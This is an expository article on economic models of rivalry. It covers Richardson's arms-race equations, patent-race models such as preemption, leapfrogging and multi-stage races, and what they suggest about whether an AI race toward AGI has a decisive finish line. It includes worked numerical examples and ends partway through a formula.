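# AI races with a finish line: how models of progress toward a decisive threshold work, and whether the threshold is credible

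## Two kinds of race model: stocks that respond to each other and progress that ends at a line

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals, or to build it sooner. Governments often speak of it as something a country can win. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race", and according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* the US government now treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. People usually place that line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A critique on Lawfare, a law and national security website, points out that most readers take the word "race" to imply a finish line, whether or not one exists.

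Formal models of rivalry are much older than AI, and two kinds are relevant here. In a stock model, each side keeps building something (weapons, in the classic case) in response to what the other has built, and nothing in the model ends the process. In a finish-line model, each side makes progress towards a fixed point, and the first to reach it takes all or most of a prize. The two kinds differ on how much a small lead is worth, and therefore on what a racer gives up by taking time over safety.

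### What a model keeps track of

A state variable is a quantity that a model tracks over time and that the players respond to. The modeller's choice of state variable limits what we can learn from the model, because players cannot react to something the model does not track. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, tracked only whether one player was ahead of, even with or behind the other. Players in that model can fear losing the lead, but they cannot speed up in response to nearing the end of a project, because the model does not track how far either has come.

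The state variables are the two sides' arms in a stock model of an arms race and the two sides' progress in a finish-line model. Because the finish line is at a known distance, each player can also work out from progress how far there is to go.

### Richardson's equations

The standard stock model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces it to Richardson's service in an ambulance unit during the First World War, when he began to describe the causes of war in equations. For two countries with arms levels x and y, he wrote:

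x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

Here x' and y' are the rates at which the two levels change. The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, and a larger k means it builds faster for each unit the rival holds. The term −ax slows the buildup as the country's own arms grow, an effect Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The constant g is grievance, a push to arm that would remain even if neither side had weapons, and a negative g represents contentment. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

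Whether arms levels settle depends on whether each round of reaction is smaller than the one before. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second country's arms eventually rise by l/b units. If the first country then reacts to that rise, its own arms eventually rise by a further k/a times as much, or kl/ab units. When kl/ab is below one, the rounds shrink and arms levels settle. When it is above one, the rounds grow, and with positive grievances both sides arm without limit. The condition for settling is therefore ab > kl, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

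If two identical countries have k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, then ab = 1 is greater than kl = 0.25, so their arms levels settle. At rest the two levels are equal and neither changes, which gives 0 = 0.5x − x + 1. Solving this gives x = 2, so each country ends up with two units of arms, whatever level it started from.

Now give one of them a head start. Call the gap d = x − y and subtract the second equation from the first. The grievances cancel, and what remains is

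d' = −(a + k)d

The gap closes because the leader carries a heavier burden from its own arms (the a in the formula) and the follower has more to react to (the k). With the numbers above, the gap shrinks at a rate of 1.5, so a lead of one unit halves in about 0.46 time units. Countries that start at 2.5 and 1.5 are then at 2.25 and 1.75, and after three time units the lead is down to about a hundredth of a unit.

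The gap closes even in a runaway arms race. With k and l raised to 1.5, both stocks grow forever, but the gap between them halves every 0.28 time units. A lead lasts only if something sustains it, such as a larger grievance. If one country's grievance is 1.3 and the other's is 1, with the original k and a, the gap settles at 0.3/1.5, or 0.2 units, regardless of which country started ahead.

Slow reactions can make the race unstable even when ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk study a version in which both countries respond to past arms levels, because intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory building take time. The race becomes unstable when the delay exceeds a critical value, which is about 1.05 time units by their formula for the numbers used here. The follower then overshoots and becomes the leader, the old leader overshoots in turn, and the swings widen.

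Richardson wrote, in a line Smith quotes, that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913, treating the two alliances as equal; the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the test. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199.2 million to £289.0 million, and the yearly increases lie close to a straight line when plotted against the total. The line implies k − a of about 0.73 a year and crosses zero at about £195 million. Richardson interpreted that total as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances would have offset. The excess above it roughly doubled every year.

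The fit is striking, but it is based on only four data points. Smith also notes that two countries' budgets can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, without either reacting to the other, and that most surveys of later work find little evidence of stable equations of this type in spending data. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but that pattern then broke down too. The equations are more useful for illustrating action and reaction than for forecasting.

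Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the difference between the two arms levels instead of to the rival's level. The lecture notes show that this version always settles, however strongly the countries react, so it cannot produce a runaway race. Richardson judged it inadequate because arms races do occur.

### A race to a line

In the simplest finish-line race, each side's progress grows at some speed v and never shrinks. The first side to reach distance D receives a prize V, the other receives nothing, and the game ends. This payoff rule is called winner-take-all.

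Suppose D is 10 and both sides move at speed 1, but one starts one unit ahead. After nine time units, the leader reaches the line and the follower is at 9. The lead is still one unit because nothing in the model reduces it, and it determines who gets V. In Richardson's symmetric example, the same head start would have almost vanished by the third time unit.

The follower can still win by moving faster, but a lead of fixed size becomes harder to overcome as both sides approach the line. From positions 1 and 0, the follower has 10 units to cover while the leader has 9, so it must move just over 11% faster to win. From 5 and 4, it must move more than 20% faster, and from 9 and 8, more than twice as fast.

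### Chance, effort and equilibrium

Research does not advance at a known speed, so most models of this kind include luck. Many represent it with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year has about a 0.2% chance of making its discovery in any given hundredth of a year, and a 37% chance of not having made it after five years. If a rival's rate is 0.1, the first laboratory makes the discovery first with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. Modellers also use hazard rates for disasters.

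With a constant hazard rate, past work also gives a laboratory no lead. A laboratory that has searched for five years without success is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that opened today. The only state variable is whether anyone has succeeded. To study leads, a modeller has to include accumulated progress, for instance by splitting the project into stages.

Other models skip the mechanics of discovery and use a contest rule, a formula that turns relative effort into a chance of winning. The usual one carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides spend x and y, the first wins with probability

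x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r sets how much effort matters relative to luck. If one side spends twice as much as the other, it wins two times in three when r = 1 and four times in five when r = 2. In the limit of infinite r, the higher spender always wins, and *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) equates this case with an auction in which every bidder pays. The rule with r = 1 matches the two laboratories above if each one's hazard rate is proportional to its spending.

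When players choose their own effort, analysts look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Take a prize of 100 and the contest rule with r = 1. If both sides spend 25, each wins half the time and nets 25 on average. A side that raises its spending to 30 while the other stays at 25 nets about 24.5, and a side that cuts to 20 nets about 24.4, so neither has reason to change. Both would be better off if each spent 1, because each would then net 49 on average, but this is not an equilibrium because either side could gain by spending more.

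Writers on Richardson's equations also use the word "equilibrium" for the point at which arms levels stop changing. The equations describe a mechanical process in which countries don't weigh their options.

### Five differences

| | Richardson's stock model | Finish-line race |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an end? | No. | Yes, when someone reaches D. |
| What is a stock worth before the end? | Arms bring security or influence while a country holds them. | Progress pays nothing by itself; it brings the prize closer. |
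| Does it wear out? | Yes, through the term −ax. | No, progress adds up. |
| What is a lead worth? | Equal rivals lose it at rate a + k. | At equal speeds it wins V. |
| How does one side's effort affect the other's? | More arms on one side always speed up building on the other. | More effort on one side can raise or lower effort on the other. |

The second row is partly interpretation, because Richardson's equations contain no payoffs. Rasmusen supplies a payoff by treating the return on an arms race as influence, which a country gets from the threat to start a war and win it. On that view, a country with nine tenths of its rival's arms has most of its rival's influence. Rasmusen notes that a patent is different because only one firm gets it, however close the loser came.

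The third row is less certain than it looks. Smith points out that a and b could stand for exhaustion, for the speed at which a country adjusts to the level it wants, or for bureaucratic inertia. The mathematics is the same and leads decay in each case, but only some of these readings involve anything wearing out.

We can use the contest rule to put numbers on the last row. With the prize at 100 and r at 1, a player's best reply to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9. The best reply rises to 25 against a rival who spends 25, then falls to 16 against one who spends 64 and to zero against one who spends 100, because the remaining chance of winning no longer justifies the spending. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, the push to arm keeps growing as the rival's stock of arms grows.

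Falling behind can have the same effect as facing a big spender. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a discouragement effect in contests made up of many separate battles. When one of two equal players happens to win early, the other sees poorer prospects and cuts its effort, and the leader can then ease off too. In some patent-race models, the effect is so strong that a small lead decides the race. A model that tracks progress towards a prize can therefore predict that rivalry dies down as one side pulls ahead, which Richardson's equations cannot produce from a lead alone.

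### Finish lines, deadlines and endless races

A finish line is a level of progress at which the race ends and the prize goes to whoever reached it. A deadline contest ends at a moment in time, either set in advance or random, and whoever is furthest ahead then wins. Rasmusen's example is an election, in which the candidates gain nothing from the campaign itself and the one ahead on polling day wins everything.

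Mutual restraint delays the end of a race only if the end depends on progress. If both sides in the race to 10 halve their speed, the same side wins, but after 18 time units instead of nine. A deadline contest would still end on the same day, with the winner having achieved less.

Organisers sometimes combine a deadline with a finish line. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition for driverless cars over a 142-mile course. The best car covered 7.32 miles, and no entrant met the standard for a prize (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024, *Tournaments with a Standard*). That car would have won under a pure deadline rule, while a pure finish-line rule would have kept the contest open until some car completed the course. A combined rule also changes when people work. In the numerical examples in *Large Tournament Games* (2018), where many players try to complete a task before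 a deadline, effort is high at the start, while the players are bunched together, and again near the dates when the reward drops, but it is low for much of the time in between.

The finish line can also be a set lead instead of a set amount of total progress. Deng and colleagues contrast a race, won by the first player to win a set number of battles, with a tug-of-war, won by the first player to get a set number of wins ahead. In a tug-of-war, each win by the follower cancels one by the leader, so the contest may never end even though it has a finish line.

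An endless race has no such rule, and players keep earning more or less according to where they stand. Richardson's arms race is endless in this sense, but an endless race does not need stocks that wear out. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology only ever advances, and whose profits at each moment rise with their own technology and fall with the rival's. Neither firm wins a final prize. A firm that stops developing keeps earning from what it has already built, but both firms face a hazard rate of disaster for as long as either one pushes the frontier forward. A finish-line race therefore needs payoffs that jump when someone reaches the line, as well as progress that accumulates.

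Not every threshold is a finish line. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a monograph of October 2026, applies two coupled Richardson-type equations to AI capabilities, with a boundary between containment and runaway growth. The £195 million in Richardson's budget data is the same type of boundary. Crossing it shifts the direction of the process from disarmament to an arms race, but the side that crosses first wins nothing by doing so, and the spending continues.

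## Patent races: when a small lead decides the outcome

A patent is the standard example of a finish line. Economists who modelled patent races around 1980 reached opposite conclusions about how much a lead matters. In some of their models, no firm can be ahead, and all of them keep racing until one succeeds. In others, a head start of a few weeks makes the rival give up at once. The conclusions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether past research improves a firm's current chances of success.

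### Races without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each buy a constant hazard rate of discovery. A firm that spends x gets a hazard rate h, which rises with x. Write a for the combined hazard rate of its rivals, V for the value of the prize on the day of discovery, and r for the yearly rate at which firms discount future money. The race is still open at time t with probability e^(−(a + h)t), and discounting multiplies the value of a prize won at that time by e^(−rt). Adding up the firm's chances of winning over all future dates gives an expected prize of

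Vh / (a + h + r)

Loury subtracts x from this, because the firm pays x as a lump sum at the start. (In Loury's own formula V/r takes the place of V, because the prize is a yearly income that lasts forever.) Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, treated x as a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. The expected profit is then

(Vh − x) / (a + h + r)

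less any fixed cost of entering.

Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 100, that the discount rate r is 0.1, and that a hazard rate of h costs 400h² a year. In equilibrium, each firm spends 4 a year, has a hazard rate of 0.1, and expects a profit of 20. If both cut their spending to 2.1 a year, each would expect a profit of 21. The discovery would take 6.9 years on average instead of 5, but the savings would outweigh the delay.

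Loury proved that this overspending is general. When the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than is best for society. A firm that raises its hazard rate lowers its rivals' chances of winning, and it has no reason to count their loss. The proof assumes that the prize equals the discovery's whole benefit to society, so it doesn't apply directly where society gains much more than the winner does. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition can make research too fast and that firms may take too few risks in choosing what to research.

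The effect of extra rivals depends on when firms pay. In Loury's model firms pay up front, and each spends less when more rivals enter, because its chance of winning falls while its cost stays the same. The first discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are looking for it. In Lee and Wilde's model firms pay until one of them makes the discovery, and each spends more when more rivals enter, because rivals also shorten the time it has to pay. With the numbers above, a firm without rivals would spend 3 a year, each of two firms would spend 4, and each of three about 4.6. An AI laboratory that builds its own data centres is closer to Loury's case, and one that rents computing power by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

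In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) lets firms change their spending over time and in response to everyone's accumulated knowledge. Each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, however much the firm already has. In equilibrium, firms therefore ignore knowledge levels and base their spending only on the date. They spend more as they approach the date at which they would all abandon the project. Reinganum also finds that a larger payoff for imitators reduces research, but firms still do some research even when imitators earn as much as the winner, because their rivals might all fail.

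Reinganum warned that the dependence on the date alone would not carry over to other probability distributions. This dependence comes from the assumed distribution's lack of memory, which also rules out any lead.

### When past research counts

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) dropped that assumption. In its basic model, the state variable is each firm's experience, the total time it has spent on research. A firm's hazard rate μ rises with its experience, while research costs a constant c a year. Firms cannot speed up, and at each moment they can only continue or drop out for good. Firm 1 starts at time 0 and firm 2 starts slightly later, so firm 2 has less experience for as long as both continue.

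At any moment a firm earns μV − c on average. This is negative at first and positive later, so early research is an investment. Fudenberg and colleagues impose two conditions on it. Write M(t) for the hazard that a firm has accumulated by time t, so that e^(−M(t)) is the chance that it has not yet succeeded. The first condition is that research pays for a firm that has the race to itself:

∫ e^(−rt − M(t)) (μV − c) dt > 0

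The second is that research loses money if two firms start together and neither ever quits:

∫ e^(−rt − 2M(t)) (μV − c) dt < 0

Both integrals run from time 0 to infinity. They differ only in the 2, which reflects the chance that the rival ends the race first.

Suppose a firm's hazard rate is 0.04 times its experience in years, so that it reaches 0.2 after five years. Research costs 10 a year, the prize is 80, and there is no discounting. A firm on its own needs 6.3 years on average, spends 62.7 and makes a profit of 17.3. If two firms start together and neither quits, the first discovery comes after 4.4 years on average. By then each has spent 44.3 for an even chance of winning 80, so each expects to lose 4.3.

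Suppose firm 2 starts 0.1 years (about five weeks) late. It would still win 49% of the time if both firms raced to the end, but in equilibrium it drops out immediately.

The argument works backwards from a later date. Both firms' prospects improve with experience, and eventually it becomes worthwhile for a firm to continue even if its rival never quits. Firm 1 reaches this point 5.3 months after it starts, while firm 2 would reach it 7.1 months after firm 1 starts. If both are still racing after 5.3 months, firm 1 will never quit. Firm 2 would then lose money by continuing, so it has to quit.

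Just before that date, firm 1 knows that it will soon have the race to itself, so it accepts a few days of losses and stays. Firm 2 foresees this, so it has no reason to stay. The same reasoning applies a few days earlier, and so on back to the start. Firm 1 would therefore not leave at any date, and firm 2 cannot gain by waiting for it to leave.

The argument depends only on which firm is ahead, so it holds for any lead, however small. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity. Earlier models had produced the same outcome, but only when discovery involved no luck.

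The result requires that neither firm can commit in advance. If firm 2 could bind itself to continue whatever happened, firm 1's best reply would be to leave, and firm 2 would race alone despite starting later. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such outcomes by considering only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players never rely on threats they would not want to carry out.

The prize also has to be in a middle range, large enough for one firm to expect a profit but too small for both to expect one if they stay. Within that range, a lead of any size decides this race. In the example, neither firm would start for a prize below about 63. Above about 89, firm 2 could expect a profit even against a rival that never quit, so both would stay. A longer lead doesn't widen this range by much. If its rival had a two-year head start, firm 2 would win only 36% of the time, but it would still stay for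 a prize above about 101.

### How a follower can stay in the race

Firm 2 gives up because it can never overtake its rival in accumulated knowledge, although it could still win by chance from behind. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking "leapfrogging" and describe two ways it can happen. Where leapfrogging is possible, a follower may have reason to continue even if the prize is too small for two firms.

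Suppose research has two stages, and two firms must make a preliminary invention before they can develop a patentable design. Each stage has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year. The first stage costs 8 a year, the second costs 10 a year, and the prize is 100, without discounting. If neither firm ever quit, each would expect to lose 5. But once one firm reaches the second stage, the other would lose 7.5 on average by continuing, so it quits. The leader can then expect a profit of 50 from that point. At the start, each firm therefore has an even chance of gaining 50 and expects to spend 20 on the first stage, so each expects a profit of 5 from entering. Both firms race hard for the preliminary invention, and whichever gets it has no competition afterwards.

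In that example neither firm can be ahead within a stage. Fudenberg and colleagues also analyse a first stage in which experience raises the hazard rate, so a firm that starts late is behind. This follower may still make the preliminary invention first and force the leader out. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the follower quits at the start, quits after a set time, or stays unless the leader completes the first stage early. Leapfrogging becomes less valuable with time, because a leader with enough first-stage experience will stay in the race when overtaken, and the follower will then have to compete with it in the second stage.

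The other way to leapfrog is to make progress before the rival notices. In this version, discovery involves no luck, and the first firm to accumulate a fixed number of units of research wins the prize. In each period a firm can rest, add one unit at low cost, or sprint and add two units at more than twice that cost. It knows only what its rival had done by the end of the previous period. A follower one unit behind can draw level by sprinting while the leader adds only one unit. A follower two units behind would still be behind after a sprint, so it drops out.

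Suppose the prize is 100, moving one unit costs 5, and a two-unit sprint costs 20. The leader is one unit from the line and the follower is two. If both cross in the same period, the firm with more total units wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. In equilibrium both firms randomize. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would save money by moving one unit, and the follower would then do better to sprint. The follower quits with probability 0.7 and sprints with probability 0.3, while the leader sprints with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves one unit. The follower ties 12% of the time, and its expected profit is zero. The leader's expected profit is 80, compared with 95 if it had no rival.

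Fudenberg and colleagues test the effect of the delay by halving the length of a period, along with the amount of research a firm can do in it. The follower then competes only if it is within half a unit of the leader. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower competes, and in the limit any lead makes it quit. Firms in this model can vary their speed, so the earlier result did not depend on a fixed pace of research. A leader that sees every move immediately can always respond in time, and because the follower knows this, the leader can proceed at the cheap pace.

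In this version there is no luck, so a follower two units behind has no chance of winning, however large the prize. In the basic model, by contrast, even a distant follower might make the discovery tomorrow, and a large enough prize makes that chance worth paying for.

Better information about rivals can increase effort in some contests. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) models players who arrive one after another, choose their effort once, and win with a probability equal to their share of total effort. With more than two players, letting later players see earlier choices raises total effort. Five players who see all previous choices exert more total effort than 24 who see none. Early players put in more effort to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than the early players add. Quick observation leads a follower to give up only when the leader can also act on what it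 sees. The leader in a patent race can keep responding to the follower until the end, but early players in Hinnosaar's model cannot respond after their one choice.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms may also keep their progress secret until they claim the prize. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, modelled two firms whose innovations gain value in random jumps that only the firm itself observes. Each firm pays a running cost and can patent its innovation at any time for its current value, which leaves its rival worse off than if the rival had patented first. Each firm decides when its innovation is good enough to patent, so the race has no fixed finish line. A firm that keeps improving its innovation risks its rival patenting first.

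In the model's equilibrium, a firm patents once its innovation reaches a certain value, and that threshold falls over time. All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't patented yet. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so there is little danger in waiting. Later, the rival is probably close to its own threshold, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable innovation.

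A simple example shows how much a rival can lower the threshold value at which a firm patents. Suppose that improvements come at a rate of 0.2 a year and add 10 on average, research costs 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 0.1, and the loser gets nothing. Each year it waits, a firm without a rival gains 2 on average, pays 0.2 for research, and loses a tenth of the innovation's current value to discounting, so it waits until that value reaches 18. With a rival, late in the race, each firm assumes that the other will patent as soon as it makes another improvement. Waiting then adds a 0.2 chance per year of losing everything, which lowers the threshold to 6. At the start of the race, the threshold is about 10.7 if the size of the improvements follows an exponential distribution.

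If the firms could see each other's progress, each would patent earlier for fear that the other would patent first, which would give the other a reason to patent earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under conditions this example meets, such a race ends by the time the two innovations' combined value exceeds twice the late threshold, or 12 here. Secrecy therefore makes the race longer and the winning innovation more valuable on average. When the winner's innovation doesn't affect the loser's payoff, secrecy also brings the firms' timing closer to what they would choose as a team, although they still patent earlier than a team would.

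Greater openness strengthens preemption in both this model and the 1983 one, but it has opposite effects on speed. When the finish line is fixed and a leader can drive its rival out, openness slows progress, because the remaining firm can move at the less costly pace it would choose alone. When each firm can claim the prize whenever it likes, openness makes both claim it sooner, with less finished work. An AI laboratory deciding whether to continue towards a fixed capability level is in the first situation, and one deciding when to launch a product is closer to the second.

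### What would make AI rivals surrender or stay close

An AI developer would give up soon after a rival pulled ahead only if several conditions held together. Progress would have to accumulate steadily, for instance because capability depended mostly on computing power and engineering built up over years. The leader would have to see what its rivals were doing and be able to speed up before they caught up. The follower would also have to expect a loss from continuing, either because the amount of work left was so predictable that it had no chance of winning, or because the prize was too small to cover both developers' costs.

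If AGI depended on ideas that nobody has had yet, any laboratory might have the next one, so the race would stay close and developers would compete hard until a breakthrough separated them. A hidden training run could have the same effect as the observation delay in the 1983 model if the laggard were near enough to catch up in one burst of effort.

People who talk of a decisive victory in AI usually have an enormous prize in mind. If luck plays a real part in who gets there first, a prize that large also keeps followers in the race, even when they are years behind. But the prize has to be large relative to the cost of research, so very expensive research could still leave room for only one developer.

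Income during the race would also keep rivals from quitting. Firms in these patent races earn nothing until the end, whereas an AI developer can sell what it has built so far. In the example with the five-week head start, firm 2 would stay in if sales covered an eighth of each firm's research costs. A government that had committed to funding a national project regardless of the odds would also stay in despite a rival's lead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out this kind of commitment.

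Finally, a follower has to know that it is behind. The 1983 models assume that the firms are equally efficient and that each knows what the other stands to gain. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms differ in efficiency, neither can be sure how efficient the other is or how much it stands to gain. Both may then keep racing for some time before the less efficient or less motivated one drops out, even if neither can leapfrog the other.

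## How effort changes with position and distance from the finish

In the basic 1983 patent race, firms can only continue or drop out, and a firm quits as soon as it falls behind. Real developers can also speed up or slow down, depending on who is ahead, by how much, and how far both are from the finish.

### A race in two stages

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extends Lee and Wilde's model by adding a halfway point. Two firms compete for a prize W. Each has to complete two equally difficult stages, such as research and then development, and the first to complete both takes the prize. Completing the first stage earns nothing by itself. At every moment, each firm chooses p, its hazard rate of completing its current stage, and pays c(p) per unit of time. This cost rises more and more steeply with p and includes a fixed cost f that the firm pays as long as it stays in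 the race. Each firm sees immediately when the other completes a stage.

Past work within a stage doesn't count, so a firm is ahead only when it has completed the first stage and its rival has not. The race starts level and becomes level again if the follower completes the first stage before the leader completes the second.

Grossman and Shapiro solve the race backwards, because a follower cannot tell what catching up is worth without knowing the value of a place in the last stage. Write V₁₁ for a firm's expected profit when both firms are in the last stage, p for its own success rate and q for its rival's. Then

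rV₁₁ = −c(p) + p(W − V₁₁) − qV₁₁

The left side is the return that a sum of V₁₁ would earn at the discount rate r. The right side is what the firm gets by racing. It pays c(p), gains W − V₁₁ at rate p, and loses V₁₁ at rate q. Solving for V₁₁ gives the same formula as in Lee and Wilde's one-stage race:

V₁₁ = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

The firm chooses p to make this as large as possible, which requires

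c′(p) = W − V₁₁

Here c′(p) is the cost of raising the success rate, p, by one more unit. The firm raises p until that cost equals what it would gain from a breakthrough.

The same reasoning applies when one firm is ahead. The first subscript is the number of stages a firm has completed and the second is its rival's number, so the leader expects V₁₀ and the follower V₀₁. With p for the leader's success rate and q for the follower's,

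V₁₀ = (pW + qV₁₁ − c(p)) / (r + p + q), with c′(p) = W − V₁₀

V₀₁ = (qV₁₁ − c(q)) / (r + p + q), with c′(q) = V₁₁ − V₀₁

The follower's next breakthrough only brings it level, so V₁₁ takes the place of the prize in its equations. At the start both firms choose the same p, and

V₀₀ = (pV₁₀ + pV₀₁ − c(p)) / (r + 2p), with c′(p) = V₁₀ − V₀₀

Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. They also prove that level firms work harder in the last stage than at the start, so effort peaks when both are one step from the end. A firm's best reply to a faster rival is always to speed up, because a faster rival lowers the firm's expected payoff if it does not make the next breakthrough. Under the contest rule, by contrast, one side cuts back if the other spends enough.

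### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Grossman and Shapiro. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 1 and the cost c(p) of a success rate p is 10 + p². Then c′(p) is 2p, so each firm's success rate is half of what it would gain from its next breakthrough.

In the last stage, V₁₁ = 100 − 2p. Substituting this into the formula for V₁₁ with both rates equal gives 3p² − 98p − 110 = 0, so p is 33.8 and V₁₁ is 32.5. With V₁₁ known, the leader's and follower's equations can be solved together, and their solution gives the values at the start.

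| Situation | Success rate | Spending per unit of time | Expected profit | Gain from next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm at the start | 18.1 | 336 | 23.3 | 36.1 |
| Leader | 20.3 | 421 | 59.4 | 40.6 |
| Follower | 12.7 | 171 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Each firm in the last stage | 33.8 | 1,149 | 32.5 | 67.5 |

When the follower draws level, the leader's expected profit drops from 59.4 to 32.5. Winning would now add 67.5 to that profit instead of 40.6, so the leader speeds up. The follower speeds up even more, because its next breakthrough would now win the prize. The two firms' combined spending nearly quadruples.

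The leader here has an 81% chance of winning. It has a 62% chance of finishing before the follower catches up, and if the follower does catch up, each is equally likely to win.

A firm without a rival would work at a rate of 8.6 in the first stage and 9.5 in the second. If the discount rate corresponds to 10% a year, one unit of time is ten years. The lone firm would then take a little over two years on average and spend about 20, while two rivals would finish in about eight months and spend about 50 between them.

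### When the follower quits

A firm working at rate p pays c(p)/p on average for each breakthrough. If c(p) = f + p², this average is lowest at p = √f, where it equals 2√f. The follower drops out if V₁₁, the value of drawing level, is below that minimum. In the example, the minimum cost is 6.3 and V₁₁ is 32.5, so the follower stays in the race.

The trailing firm would quit if the prize were below about 23 or the fixed cost were above about 209. Suppose the fixed cost is 250. Both firms start at a rate of 25. Once one gets ahead, the other quits, and the leader slows to 18 because it no longer has a rival. Both firms would have kept racing if they had reached the last stage together, so the competition ends only because one made its first breakthrough before the other.

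A firm that takes the lead is closer to the prize, which gives it a reason to speed up, but its rival may ease off or leave, which gives it a reason to slow down. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with prizes from 20 to 500, fixed costs from 10 to 200 and a wide range of discount rates and cost curves. When the follower stayed in the race, the leader usually sped up, although it slowed down in some cases where speeding up cost little. A firm that fell behind never sped up in the simulations.

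Falling behind usually discourages a firm in this model, but it can also make the firm speed up. In one constructed example, each firm can work slowly at no cost or quickly at a fixed cost. Both start slowly, then switch to the higher speed after the first breakthrough and stay there, even though each would rather go slowly for the whole race if the other did too.

### Sharing results brings the sprint forward

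Firms work hardest when they are level near the end, so closing a gap late in the race makes it fiercer. Grossman and Shapiro apply this to licensing, in which the leader sells its first-stage result to the follower. The follower saves the cost of repeating the work, but both firms then enter the most expensive part of the race. In their worked example, licensing would reduce the firms' combined expected profit from 66.5 to 65.0, so the leader would have no reason to sell. Licensing can be profitable when discount rates are higher or speeding up is more expensive.

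A joint venture covering only the first stage has a similar effect. In the example, the partners would run two laboratories at a rate of about 6 each, compared with 18 each if they were rivals. Their combined expected profit at the start would rise from 46.6 to 52.9. But both would then have the first-stage result, and each would move to a rate of 34 as soon as the venture ended. Similarly, AI developers who pooled their early research and competed afterwards would spend less and face less time pressure at the beginning, but they would be certain to start level at the stage where each has most reason to hurry.

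Awarding the prize earlier has the opposite effect. If the first firm to complete stage one received a patent that shut out the other, the winner could finish alone at a rate of 9.5. But the firms would compete harder for that patent, starting at a rate of 27 instead of 18.

### Longer races

When a race has more stages, a model must account for the size of the lead. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, solved two such races, both without discounting or fixed costs, so nobody ever quits. In the tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, effort depends only on the gap. When the gap is one stage, the leader works as hard as when the players were tied, and the follower works half as hard. At two stages, the leader works at half the tied rate and the follower at an eighth. At three, they work at an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the tied rate.

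The odds that the leader completes the next stage are 2 to 1 with a one-stage lead, 4 to 1 with a two-stage lead, and 8 to 1 with a three-stage lead. If the winning margin is at least three stages, a player who gets one stage ahead wins about 80% of the time, and a player who gets two stages ahead wins about 96% of the time.

In Vickers's other race, the first player to complete three stages wins. For a prize of 100, a player's success rate depends on how many stages each player has left, as follows.

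| | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player has 1 left | 66.7 | 37.8 | 17.0 |
| Player has 2 left | 25.0 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Player has 3 left | 6.9 | 19.0 | 29.9 |

Players who are level work harder as they approach the finish, with effort rising from 29.9 to 35.9 to 66.7. The leader always works harder than the follower, and a player with one stage left beats a rival with two left about 80% of the time. But a leader works less hard once the rival is too far behind to be much of a threat. Against a rival with three stages left, a player's effort falls from 30.8 with two stages to go to 17.0 with one to go.

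Harris and Vickers (1987) developed both models in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In the tug-of-war, they show that the leader makes the greater effort and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. For a race to a fixed line, they obtain the same results only under certain conditions. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, found a similar discouragement effect in races with continuous progress, more general costs, and players who may differ in ability.

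These longer races confirm Grossman and Shapiro's ranking of leader and follower, and help explain why the 1983 result was so extreme. Vickers notes that if the same distance is divided into more and smaller stages, effort at any given lead falls towards zero. If each stage is split into three, a one-stage lead that wins 80% of the time becomes a three-stage lead that wins more than 99% of the time, because luck averages out over many small steps. A given lead in AI should therefore be more decisive if progress comes from many small improvements than if it depends on two or three breakthroughs.

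### When a follower works harder than the leader

These staged races ignore past work within a stage. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets past work count and finds that followers can outwork leaders. In that model a single discovery wins the race. A firm's hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

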